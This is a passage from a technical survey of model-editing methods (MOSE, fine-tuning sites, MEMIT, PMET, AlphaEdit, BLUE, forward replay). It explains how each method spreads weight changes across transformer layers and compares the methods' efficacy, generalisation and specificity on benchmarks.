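where K₀ holds keys to preserve, K₁ holds the new keys, V₁ holds their target values, and λ sets the weight on preservation. The solution comes from a standard matrix factorisation. Multiplying by R leaves the overall size of W unchanged however many edits follow, which prevents the weight growth that damages sequential editing. The cost is that some targets are out of reach. In the earlier worked example, the value (1, 1) had to become (1, 3). A rotation can point it in the right direction, but the closest it can come is about (0.45, 1.34).

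After 4,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE had 98.9% efficacy, 98.6% generalisation and 89.7% specificity. AlphaEdit, the strongest alternative tested, had 90.2%, 82.6% and 78.3%.

It is harder to say how much of this advantage comes from the choice of site. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues compared a fixed layer, a single layer chosen for each fact, and the chosen layer with its neighbours. The fixed layer performed worst and the three-layer version best. This supports choosing a layer for each fact, but they did not test a fixed block of three layers, which might have done as well as the full method. They also did not compare their selection rule with a golden layer found by trial. The rule may help partly by spreading thousands of edits over more matrices, since different facts can go to different layers.

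### Fine-tuning at 160 sites

ROME and MOSE calculate their weight changes with a formula. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the model gives the new answers, so researchers can apply it to almost any part of a model. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to compare sites. In each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they separately trained the whole layer, the attention module, the MLP, the MLP's first matrix and its down-projection, for a total of 160 sites. Each run taught the model 1,000 zsRE facts. They repeated the sweep on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

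Efficacy was nearly perfect at almost every site, including attention modules, and was most stable in the down-projection. This agrees with the ROME results on GPT-J. High efficacy therefore does little to narrow the choice of site.

Generalisation and general ability varied more. Edits generalised to paraphrases best when made in early layers, around 3–8, with a smaller peak around layers 20–25. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP helped generalisation, but training a single MLP matrix better preserved performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and translation. Edits to later layers preserved that performance best. The best site for generalisation is therefore usually not the best for preserving general ability.

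Yang and colleagues prioritised general ability, and chose the down-projection in layer 22 for Llama, all of layer 23 for Mistral and the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen. They also tried training several layers or the entire model, but rejected these options because they performed poorly and damaged general ability. They did not publish figures for those runs, so it is unclear how large the difference was or which combinations they tried.

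### Training order and 100,000 edits

Their method, LocFT-BF, combines these sites with a change in training order. Earlier editing studies typically trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next without returning, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. LocFT-BF uses breadth-first training, the normal practice outside editing, which goes through the whole set of facts several times and makes a small adjustment on each pass.

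An experiment on Llama compared the two orders, using 1,000 zsRE facts and an existing fine-tuning method. Switching from depth-first to breadth-first training raised efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7% and generalisation from 67.2% to 91.8%. After depth-first training, the model gave the right answer for 51% of the first fifth of the facts and 96% of the last fifth, so later facts had overwritten earlier ones. After breadth-first training, it gave the right answer for at least 97% of the facts in every fifth. Averaging the adjustments over small groups of facts, instead of updating after each one, also reduced the damage to general ability.

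LocFT-BF then scaled to 100,000 zsRE edits. On Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than most editing studies use, it reached 99.8% efficacy in free generation and 57.6% generalisation, while the model's average score on general tasks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. On the 7B and 8B models, general ability dropped sharply beyond 20,000 edits with the two rival methods that the researchers considered strong enough to include.

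Breadth-first training returns to every fact, which makes it closer to batch editing than to sequential editing, as they describe it. To add a fact later, a maintainer would add it to the stored collection and train again. That may be practical, but it is easier than preserving earlier edits without access to them. The tests measured damage on general tasks but not on neighbouring facts, so they do not show whether 100,000 edits altered what the model recalls about similar subjects.

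Comparisons with MOSE are unreliable because testing differs between studies. Xu and colleagues report 95.2% efficacy for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B after 4,000 CounterFact edits, while Yang and colleagues measured 32.2% on the Instruct version after 3,000.

### One layer or several

*Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for fine-tuning different numbers of layers. Its full method fine-tunes the MLP in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then averages the result with the original model. The layer comparison concerns the fine-tuning stage and uses zsRE. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) provides a contrast, with 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The two studies test specificity differently, so these scores are comparable only within each study.

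| Study | Layers trained | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 5 | 75.7% | 73.3% | 27.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | 4–6 | 67.0% | 63.0% | 16.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | All | 12.9% | 12.6% | 1.9% |
| Gangadhar and Stratos | 3–5 | 98.8% | 96.8% | 80.2% |
| Gangadhar and Stratos | All | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |

Both studies provide evidence against training the whole model, but they differ on how well training a three-layer block works. Training order probably explains part of the difference. Fu and colleagues compared runs that trained on each fact for up to 30 consecutive steps and did not return to it. When they divided the same 30 steps into five passes, efficacy at layer 5 alone rose from 75.7% to 99.4%. The nine-point loss from adding two layers might therefore shrink or disappear with a better training order.

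Gangadhar and Stratos trained in the ordinary way and mixed in facts that should stay the same, so training discouraged excessive changes to the model. Their comparison is also flawed, because the all-layer run used LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a low-rank matrix, and the three-layer run did not. LoRA may not explain the whole 4.6-point gap between the two GPT-J runs, since removing it on GPT-2 XL raised the combined score by only 1.5 points.

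In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested combinations of layers more thoroughly by using a model with only six layers and 31 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on invented facts about 120,000 subjects, so they could check exactly what an edit disturbed. They then fine-tuned every combination of the six layers, changing the MLPs, the attention modules or both.

Training one module in any layer was enough to make a single edit, and training fewer layers generally preserved more of the other facts. With ten edits, training more layers tended to help. Among successful runs that changed only MLPs, training just the first and last layers preserved the most other facts. So the best number of sites can depend on the number of edits, even within one method.

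By contrast, ROME needed to edit the first layer of the same model. Tracing also identified the first MLP at the subject's position, so it matched the best site for ROME but did not reveal that the last layer was useful for fine-tuning. A likely reason is that ROME depends on later attention to carry its change forward from the subject, while fine-tuning can also change how the last layer turns information at the end of the prompt into an answer.

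But an edit near the output may leave related knowledge unchanged. In another version of the data, two relations always had matching values. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained the last MLP to make the model forget the first relation, the second tended to remain intact. High accuracy on other facts can therefore mean that the model still contains the original information and has only stopped expressing it in one form.

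### Why the best number of sites depends on the method

Spreading a closed-form edit, which a formula computes in one step, over several layers can reduce the disturbance to ordinary keys. The disturbance grows with the square of the edit residual, so if n similar layers each supply 1/n of the required change, each causes 1/n² of the original disturbance, and the total is 1/n of the original. In the earlier worked example, using two layers would reduce the disturbance from 3.2 to 0.8 in each layer, or 1.6 in total. This reduction depends on the layers disturbing other facts in different ways, because errors that all shift the same fact in the same direction add up to the original error.

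Fine-tuning does not automatically benefit in this way, because ordinary gradient descent has no term that protects common keys. Each extra layer gives it more ways to fit the new answers while damaging other behaviour. At the same learning rate, updating three layers also takes a larger total step than updating one, although each layer's gradient is calculated with the others held fixed. Training only one layer limits both problems. Mixing in unedited facts is another way to limit them, which may be why the three-layer block in GPT-J worked well.

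Fine-tuning also needs less extra storage. A down-projection in Llama-3-8B receives keys with 14,336 dimensions, so it could not meet ROME's exact constraint for 100,000 independent keys. Fine-tuning only has to make the right words more probable than the alternatives. Many different values can do that, so one matrix can hold far more edits.

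## MEMIT and AlphaEdit: spreading edits over a block of layers

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) divides a change among several consecutive layers and can insert thousands of facts in one computation. Meng and colleagues developed it because ROME began to degrade after a few dozen edits. Many later methods, including PMET and AlphaEdit, keep most of its procedure and change one or two steps.

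### The edit window and the target state

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layers that MEMIT edits. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then repeated the test with the MLPs at the subject's last token frozen, as they had for GPT-2 XL. The gap between the two tests, which indicates how much recall depends on those MLPs, was large in the early-middle layers and shrank after layer 8. They had used a similar result to choose a single layer for ROME, but for MEMIT they chose the whole range, layers 3–8. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, they edited layers 6–10.

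Every MLP in the window adds its output to the same residual stream, so several layers can each supply part of a change. For each fact, MEMIT finds a target state for the whole residual stream at the subject's last token, in the last layer of the window. ROME's target is the output of a single MLP. MEMIT uses gradient descent, with 25 steps in GPT-J, to find a vector to add to the original state so that the new answer becomes likely after a variety of random prefixes. The vector's length is limited to three quarters of the original state's. This search doesn't change the weights, so an editor can find the targets for all the facts before making any edits.

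### Dividing the edit residual

MEMIT then works through the window from the shallowest layer to the deepest. At each layer, it takes these steps:

1. Run the model with all the changes made so far, and read each fact's key at this layer and its current state at the end of the window.
2. Subtract the current state from the target state to get the remaining edit residual.
3. Divide the residual by the number of layers left, counting this one.
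4. Change the down-projection so that each key returns its old value plus this share.

If L is the last layer of the window, z the target state and h(L) the current state there, the share at layer l is

(z − h(L)) / (L − l + 1).

In GPT-J, layer 3 must therefore supply a sixth of the residual, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 everything still left. If every layer supplied its share exactly and every contribution reached layer 8 intact, each would contribute a sixth of the total. The recalculation is necessary because changing layer 3 alters the input to layer 4, which changes the keys there.

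### The update for a batch

At each layer, MEMIT has to store many new pairs at once. It does not force the matrix to return every new value exactly, as ROME does. It minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs:

|W′K₀ − V₀|² + |W′K₁ − V₁|²,

where K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

W′(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

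Like ROME, MEMIT assumes that training left W as the best fit to the old pairs, so WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Writing W′ as W + Δ and subtracting this equation leaves

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ.

The columns of V₁ − WK₁ are the shares that this layer has to supply. If R stands for that matrix, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here λC replaces the unknown K₀K₀ᵀ. C is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary keys, and λ acts as the number of such keys to protect. Meng and colleagues used λ = 15,000 for GPT-J. ROME doesn't need λ, because the scale of C cancels out of its formula.

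Under the formula, a layer editing a single fact supplies only the fraction q / (1 + q) of its share, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ is large when the fact's key differs from ordinary keys. In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, q is 1.25 when λ = 1, which gives the five ninths found there. The fraction is always below one because protecting the old facts makes the edit less accurate on the new one.

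### Why several imperfect changes can beat one

Suppose that q = 1 in each of five layers, so each layer supplies half its share, and that every contribution reaches the end of the window intact. The residual starts at 1.

| Layer | Share | Amount supplied | Residual left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
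| 5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One such layer would leave a residual of 0.5. Five such layers would leave half as much, because each layer's share includes part of what the earlier ones failed to supply. Their contributions are no longer equal, and the last is about two and a half times the first.

Using five layers also causes less disturbance, because the disturbance from a layer grows with the square of the amount it supplies. A single layer that supplies 0.5 causes 0.25 units of disturbance, while the five amounts in the table cause 0.13 units in total. Updating a single layer twice would also reduce the residual to 0.25, but that layer would then have supplied 0.75 and caused 0.56 units of disturbance. As before, this comparison assumes that different layers disturb other facts in different ways.

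Each additional layer helps less than the one before. Two layers would leave 0.38 of the residual, three 0.31 and ten 0.18. In a real model, the layers' contributions also weaken and change direction as they move up the residual stream. Chen and colleagues found that about a third of the residual remained after AlphaEdit had changed five layers of Llama-3-8B.

### Ten thousand facts at once

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on up to 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, far more than earlier editors could handle. The fine-tuning baseline changed one layer of GPT-J, with a penalty on large weights.

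| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | No edit | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

Fine-tuning matched MEMIT's efficacy but made the model's writing much more repetitive. On a measure that falls with repetition, the fine-tuned model scored 294, compared with 620 for MEMIT and 622 for the unedited model. MEMIT did lower GPT-J's specificity by about ten points. On 10,000 zsRE facts, MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% generalisation.

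MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make the whole batch of edits on GPT-J, including six and a half hours to find the target states. ROME needed more than twelve hours for the same number of edits. MEMIT's searches are independent, so they could run in parallel on more hardware, whereas ROME's can't because it makes its edits one at a time.

With every method, the sport an athlete plays was harder to change than other facts. For that relation and for the owners of products, MEMIT traded generalisation against specificity. When one batch mixed two kinds of fact, the result was close to the average of the two kinds edited separately. The team also inserted true facts into GPT-J. For the results of the November 2022 elections in the United States, efficacy was 100% and generalisation was 94%. In another trial, they taught the model which constellations 289 stars belong to, and its accuracy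 rose from 53% to 86%.

They compared five edit windows to test the choice of sites. Four were in the region where tracing had found a strong effect, and using more layers there improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. A window of late MLPs did considerably worse, as did edits to attention modules. These results favour editing several layers with this formula, and fit the later finding that averaged traces can identify a good region.

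The efficacy figures come from a lenient test, because CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. *NAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counted an edit as successful only if the model produced the new answer. By this criterion, MEMIT succeeded on 98.5% of edits when it made 200 edits to Llama-2-7B, but on 86.8% when it made 1,000. Placing 50 tokens of other text before the prompts reduced success on the 200 edits to 77.4%.

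Dai and colleagues blame interference between facts in the same batch. K₁K₁ᵀ and RK₁ᵀ are sums over all the facts, and the formula cannot fully separate facts whose terms in those sums are similar. With the 50-token prefixes, the ten facts whose keys most resembled those of other edits had a success rate of 28%, compared with 54% for the ten with the most distinctive keys. Their remedy, NAMET, puts padding tokens before the prompt while searching for the target state, which makes the targets more distinct. It kept efficacy above 90% with 10,000 edits on all six models they tried.

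### PMET: separating attention from the MLP

MEMIT's target describes the whole residual stream, but the method changes only MLP weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *PMET* that this target contains information the MLP does not need to supply. PMET searches for two vectors at the last layer of the window, one added to the attention output and one to the MLP output. It then uses only the MLP vector to change the weights.

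Li and colleagues leave the attention weights unchanged because of measurements on 1,209 facts in GPT-J. At the final token, the direction of the MLP outputs stabilised after about layer 15, while attention outputs kept changing. They infer that attention mostly holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact should not alter. This evidence is indirect, but editing the attention weights as well made results slightly worse overall.

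PMET also divides the residual by the square root of the number of layers left, which gives the early layers larger shares. In the five-layer example, this rule would leave a residual of 0.13 instead of 0.25 and raise the total disturbance by about a fifth. The results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J show a similar trade-off.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
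| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| PMET | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
| PMET with MEMIT's sharing rule | 96.7% | 78.4% | 77.3% |
| PMET without the attention vector | 98.9% | 89.0% | 71.6% |
| PMET with attention weights also edited | 99.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

PMET generalised much worse than MEMIT when both used MEMIT's sharing rule. A likely explanation is that PMET discards part of the change it finds, and the rest is too weak unless the layers receive larger shares. PMET's advantage over MEMIT therefore depends heavily on the size of the shares, and that advantage came with a small loss of specificity.

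### AlphaEdit: using directions that ordinary keys do not use

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this trade-off by confining each change to directions in which ordinary keys have almost no component. It keeps MEMIT's target states and sharing rule. It edits the same layers as MEMIT in GPT-J, and layers 4–8 in Llama-3-8B.

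The method collects 100,000 keys from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction in which ordinary keys have large components. AlphaEdit keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.01 and places them in the columns of a matrix U. The projection matrix P = UUᵀ then removes every other component from a vector. If the eigenvalues in question were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero as well, and so for any change Δ,

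(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer would return exactly the same values for all the sampled keys. The directions that P keeps form the null space. AlphaEdit can compute P once and reuse it for every later edit.

Suppose keys have three components, and the third is always zero in ordinary keys. P then turns the Eiffel Tower's key, (1, 1, 1), into (0, 0, 1). An edit to the tower responds only to the third component, so the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) return the same values as before. However, AlphaEdit could not edit a subject whose key was (1, 1, 0).

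For a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit also keeps a record of the keys it has already edited, Kₚ. It chooses the change that minimises

|(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁|² + |ΔP|² + |ΔPKₚ|².

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages any shift in the values of earlier edits. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Liu and colleagues show that, apart from the term for small changes, this is MEMIT's formula with an infinite weight on the old facts, the opposite extreme from ROME.

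Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, in 20 groups of 100.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

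AlphaEdit also preserved Llama-3's scores on six tests of general language ability through 3,000 edits, while the model's scores under the rival methods fell towards zero after 2,000.

Specificity on Llama-3 fell by more than 21 points even with the projection, which Fang and colleagues present as a guarantee that edits leave preserved knowledge undisturbed. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, since the eigenvalues are small rather than zero. It does not cover a neighbouring landmark whose key shares the Eiffel Tower's unusual components, because an AlphaEdit change responds to exactly those components.

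Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the released code and obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity on all three original models. They could not reproduce the scores for how closely generated text matches the new fact, and did not find out why. AlphaEdit's advantage varied across newer model families. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, efficacy was 91.7% and specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. In longer sequences of edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

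### Why one-at-a-time editing fails sooner

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, earlier than the decline Suresh and Hariharan observed, but the tests differ. Liu and colleagues made one edit per step, so 2,000 edits meant 2,000 separate weight changes. Fang and colleagues made the same number of edits in only 20 weight changes. The number of weight changes therefore probably matters as well as the number of facts edited.

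Liu and colleagues also tested each method with and without a record of earlier keys. Versions without the record typically degraded within a few hundred edits, while those with it lasted for thousands. In one run, MEMIT with the record declined sharply only at around 6,000 edits. For long sequences of edits, the record seems to matter more than the null-space projection.

Even so, a record of keys does not make a sequence equivalent to a batch. The batch solution depends on the edits through two running totals:

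A = λC + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ.

Here rᵢ is the residual for fact i, measured on the original weights W₀. The edited matrix is W₀ + BA⁻¹. To add a new fact, a maintainer can add one term to each of the totals A and B, then recompute the matrix from W₀. This gives the same result as adding all the facts at once, and A and B stay the same size however many edits they contain.

The same step can also be written as a correction to the accumulated change, Δ:

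Δ′ = Δ + (r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where A already includes the new key. The term Δk is what earlier edits already do to the new fact's value, and the update subtracts it. AlphaEdit finds each new target on the edited model and adds the full residual to whatever is already there, so changes in the same direction can pile up.

### How fast the weights grow

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-dimensional case. Suppose the weight is a single number, and every key, every residual and λC equal 1. Each step adds 1/2 to the weight if there is no record of earlier edits, but with a record of keys, step t adds 1/(t + 1), because A grows with every edit. The batch-equivalent update gives a total change of t/(t + 1) after t edits.

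| Edits | No record | Record of keys | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The columns follow the linear, logarithmic and constant upper bounds that Liu and colleagues prove for full matrices. The bounds assume that keys and residuals stay below a fixed size and that the keys together cover every direction. They describe the worst case, in which every change points the same way. Real weights can grow faster than these bounds once a model starts to collapse, because a damaged model produces larger keys and residuals, which can exceed the assumed size limit.

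In the experiments, the batch-equivalent methods lasted longest. After 10,000 single CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the MEMIT version had 91.3% efficacy, down from 98.8% after the first 1,000. Accuracy on a sentiment test fell from 83.0% to 81.5%. Between those two points, the size of the weight matrix in the first edited layer still grew by about a quarter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlphaEdit version kept 20.8% of unrelated answers correct after 10,000 edits. The score is strict, and even two methods that leave the original weights untouched reached only 21.6%, so the edits did little damage.

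Rounding errors can undo some of the benefit. Recomputing the matrix from the running totals reproduced the batch result exactly, but a faster version that updates the inverse of A at each step drifted to 81.2% efficacy on Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues' reported time of 9 hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit, is for this faster version.

Their main experiments also left out MEMIT's sharing rule and treated each edited layer as a separate problem, which keeps the equivalence with batch editing exact. In a further test on Qwen3-8B, they restored the sharing rule and found the target states on the original model. After 10,000 sequential CounterFact edits, efficacy was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for a true batch. Finding each target on the current model instead raised efficacy to 93.8%, and on zsRE this version beat the batch by seven points.

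In batch editing of the same five layers, the sharing rule gave 92.1% efficacy on CounterFact, and solving separate problems gave 91.3%. On zsRE, the scores were 91.3% and 90.9%. Dividing the residual step by step may therefore add little to the benefit of editing several layers.

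## BLUE, forward replay and DOW-KE: coordinating the edited layers

MEMIT and AlphaEdit find one target state at the last layer of the edit window and give each layer an equal share of the remaining edit residual. This rule works well only if a change in an early layer reaches the last layer at nearly full strength and in the same direction. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that it usually does not. Researchers have proposed three main repairs. BLUE finds separate targets for two layers, forward replay derives every layer's target from the first one, and DOW-KE drops the targets and optimises the weight changes directly.

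### How much of each change arrives

In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into layers 4–8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each layer, they measured the cosine between the written change and its effect at layer 8. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. They also measured how much of the original residual was left at layer 8 after each step, for MEMIT and a variant that gives every layer the whole remaining residual instead of a share.

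| Layer | Cosine | Residual left, equal shares | Residual left, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 96% | 119% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 91% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.54 | 83% | 74% |
| 7 | 0.72 | 69% | 56% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 36% | 23% |

Editing five layers worked better than editing layer 8 alone, which left 55% of the residual. But in the five-layer edit, layers 4 and 5 together removed only nine percentage points, while layer 8 removed 33.

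Simple geometry explains why the early layers contribute so little. If the target is at distance 1, and a change of length s arrives at an angle with cosine c, the new distance is

√(1 − 2sc + s²).

The remaining distance is smallest when s = c. At layer 4, where c is 0.34, even a change of the best length leaves 94% of the distance, and any change longer than 0.68 moves the state further from the target. The undivided variant evidently overshot in this way at layer 4.

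Besides the problem with direction, each layer writes less than its assigned share of the change. Chen and colleagues measured this loss locally, before the change had passed through any other layer, and found that with AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B each layer wrote only about half its share. This shortfall occurs because the closed-form update balances the new facts against the old ones.

These two losses are enough to account for MEMIT's results. If each layer writes half its share, and the change keeps its length but arrives at the measured angle, the formula predicts that 97%, 93%, 85%, 72% and 36% of the residual will remain after each of the five layers in turn, all within three points of the measured values. Without any change of direction, 25% would remain at the end. If every layer wrote its full share, nothing would remain, because layer 8 would correct all the earlier errors. Incomplete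 writing is therefore the basic cause of the leftover residual, and the change of direction makes it larger. The calculation works only for small changes. In the undivided variant, it predicts that 95% will remain after layer 4, but the measured figure is 119%.

An edit can succeed even if it leaves a residual, because the search for a target state usually goes further than the new answer requires. Chen and colleagues multiplied all of AlphaEdit's weight changes by a constant. Larger changes improved efficacy and generalisation but reduced specificity. The combined score peaked when the changes were 10% smaller than normal, so making every change larger is not a useful repair.

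Side effects can also depend on several layers together. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested this by saving MEMIT's five weight changes and reapplying them separately to the original model. The full set lowered a measure of the model's judgement from about 1 to 0.62. Any one change alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03, so testing one layer at a time would have missed this damage. The five separate effects added up to about 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the full set.

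### Why the direction changes

A small change δ in layer l's output changes the output of the last layer in the edit window by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last layer's output with respect to layer l's. Equal sharing would work exactly if Jδ pointed in the same direction as δ, which requires δ to be an eigenvector of J with a positive eigenvalue. Liu and colleagues see no reason to expect this, because the direction of δ depends on the layers before and after the edit window, while J depends only on the layers between l and the end of the window.

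Sharing can still help under a weaker condition, that Jδ has a positive component along δ. To see when this holds, split J into a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the component along δ, because δᵀAδ is always zero. This leaves

δᵀJδ = δᵀSδ,

which is positive for every δ if S is positive definite. A rotation in two dimensions gives a simple example. For a rotation by an angle θ, S is cos θ times the identity matrix, so the condition holds as long as θ is less than 90 degrees.

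A transformer need not meet this condition, but the residual stream makes it more likely, since it carries the original change upwards and later layers only add to it. The measured cosines correspond to angles of about 44 degrees for layer 7 and 70 degrees for layer 4. Extending the window to earlier layers would probably bring the angle closer to 90 degrees, so the extra layers would contribute little.

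Dividing the residual among layers helps keep each change small, which is safer when the change's final direction is uncertain. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME amplified the signal 35-fold at its single edited layer in GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT increased it only modestly across layers 13–17.

### BLUE: separate targets for the first and last layers

Before the replay study, Li and colleagues tested equal sharing with simulated edits to 200 CounterFact facts. Without changing the weights, they added one layer's share of the residual to that layer's MLP output and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, where 1 is the largest possible rise. The last layer scored close to 1, all the others scored below 0.7, and the first scored below 0.1 in Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. When they optimised a separate target for each layer, every layer scored close to 1.

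This test exaggerates the fault in equal sharing, because the first of five layers receives only a fifth of the residual and MEMIT does not rely on that fifth alone to produce the answer. The cosines are better evidence because they compare directions regardless of length. But the simulated edits show that any layer in the window can produce the new answer if it has a suitable target of its own.

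Li and colleagues also derived a bound on the error in the weight change. Let Rₗ be the residual that layer l would need if it had its own target, and R_L the residual at the last layer, L. Let Q = K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ be the part of the update that depends only on the keys. Then

|Δ* − Δ| ≤ (|Rₗ − R_L| + (L − l)|R_L|) |Q|,

where Δ* is the change computed from Rₗ and Δ is the change computed from the share. The first term grows as the two layers' residuals become less alike, and in the experiments they became less alike with distance. The second term grows with the number of layers between them.

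The bound makes distance look more harmful than the proof requires. An earlier line in the proof has the factor (L − l)/(L − l + 1) in place of L − l. For layer 4 in a window that ends at layer 8, that factor is 0.8 instead of 4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a growing upper bound does not prove that the actual error grows. They argue that the error increases over a sequence of edits because the record of earlier keys grows, but the record enters Q through an inverse, so its growth would normally make Q smaller. Their experiments give better support, since BLUE's lead over equal sharing in efficacy and generalisation tended to widen with larger batches and longer sequences.

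One experiment measured how many layers an edit needs by optimising a target for each layer in turn and then updating that layer. The search for each target stopped once the loss was low enough. In Llama-3-8B, it took an average of 25 steps at layer 4, 11.1 at layer 5, 0.6 at layer 6, and none at layers 7 and 8. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL showed a similar decline, and updating two layers was usually enough.

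BLUE (Boundary Layer Update) therefore changes only the first and last layers of the window, and finds a separate target for each. Li and colleagues chose the first layer because equal sharing works worst there, and kept the last because existing methods already compute a target there. The step counts came from updating neighbouring layers, so they do not explain this choice. In a separate test with 30 batches of 100 facts on Llama-3-8B, layers 4 and 8 worked best for all four methods Li and colleagues tried.

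The next table shows the effect of adding BLUE when editing 2,000 CounterFact facts in 20 successive batches.

| Model | Original method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 94.1% | 51.6% → 83.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% → 99.9% | 94.2% → 97.3% | 67.9% → 75.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% → 99.7% | 95.5% → 96.9% | 63.6% → 74.6% |
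| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% → 99.8% | 96.4% → 97.1% | 75.5% → 75.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5% → 99.4% | 94.0% → 96.0% | 66.4% → 76.6% |

BLUE improved 86 of the 96 scores in the full comparison, by an average of 36%. That average depends heavily on methods that had performed badly on Llama-3-8B, where MEMIT improved by 130% and PRUNE, which limits the accumulated weight change, by 145%. AlphaEdit improved by only 2.5% on Llama-3-8B, 0.03% on GPT-J and 4% on GPT-2 XL.

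With BLUE, MEMIT also kept Llama-3-8B's general language ability largely intact through 3,000 edits. But on the larger Llama-2-13B, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy on CounterFact only from 79.2% to 79.6%.

With 10,000 facts in a single batch, BLUE inserted more facts but lowered specificity. On GPT-J, it raised MEMIT's generalisation from 87.1% to 97.4% but lowered specificity from 74.1% to 64.9%. On Llama-3-8B, generalisation rose from 74.1% to 93.8% and specificity fell from 84.2% to 79.3%. This is probably because BLUE closes more of the residual and so changes the weights more. Equal sharing sometimes protects neighbouring facts only because its edits are weaker.

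### Forward replay: deriving all the targets from the first

BLUE's two targets may not fit together. Many internal states can lead to the same answer, so two independent searches may find states that do not belong to the same computation. Forward replay avoids this by searching only once, at the start of the window:

1. At the subject's last token, adjust the output of the first edited layer until the model gives the new answer.
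2. Run the model forward from that state, without changing any weights.
3. Save the state at the same token in each later layer of the window, and use it as that layer's target.
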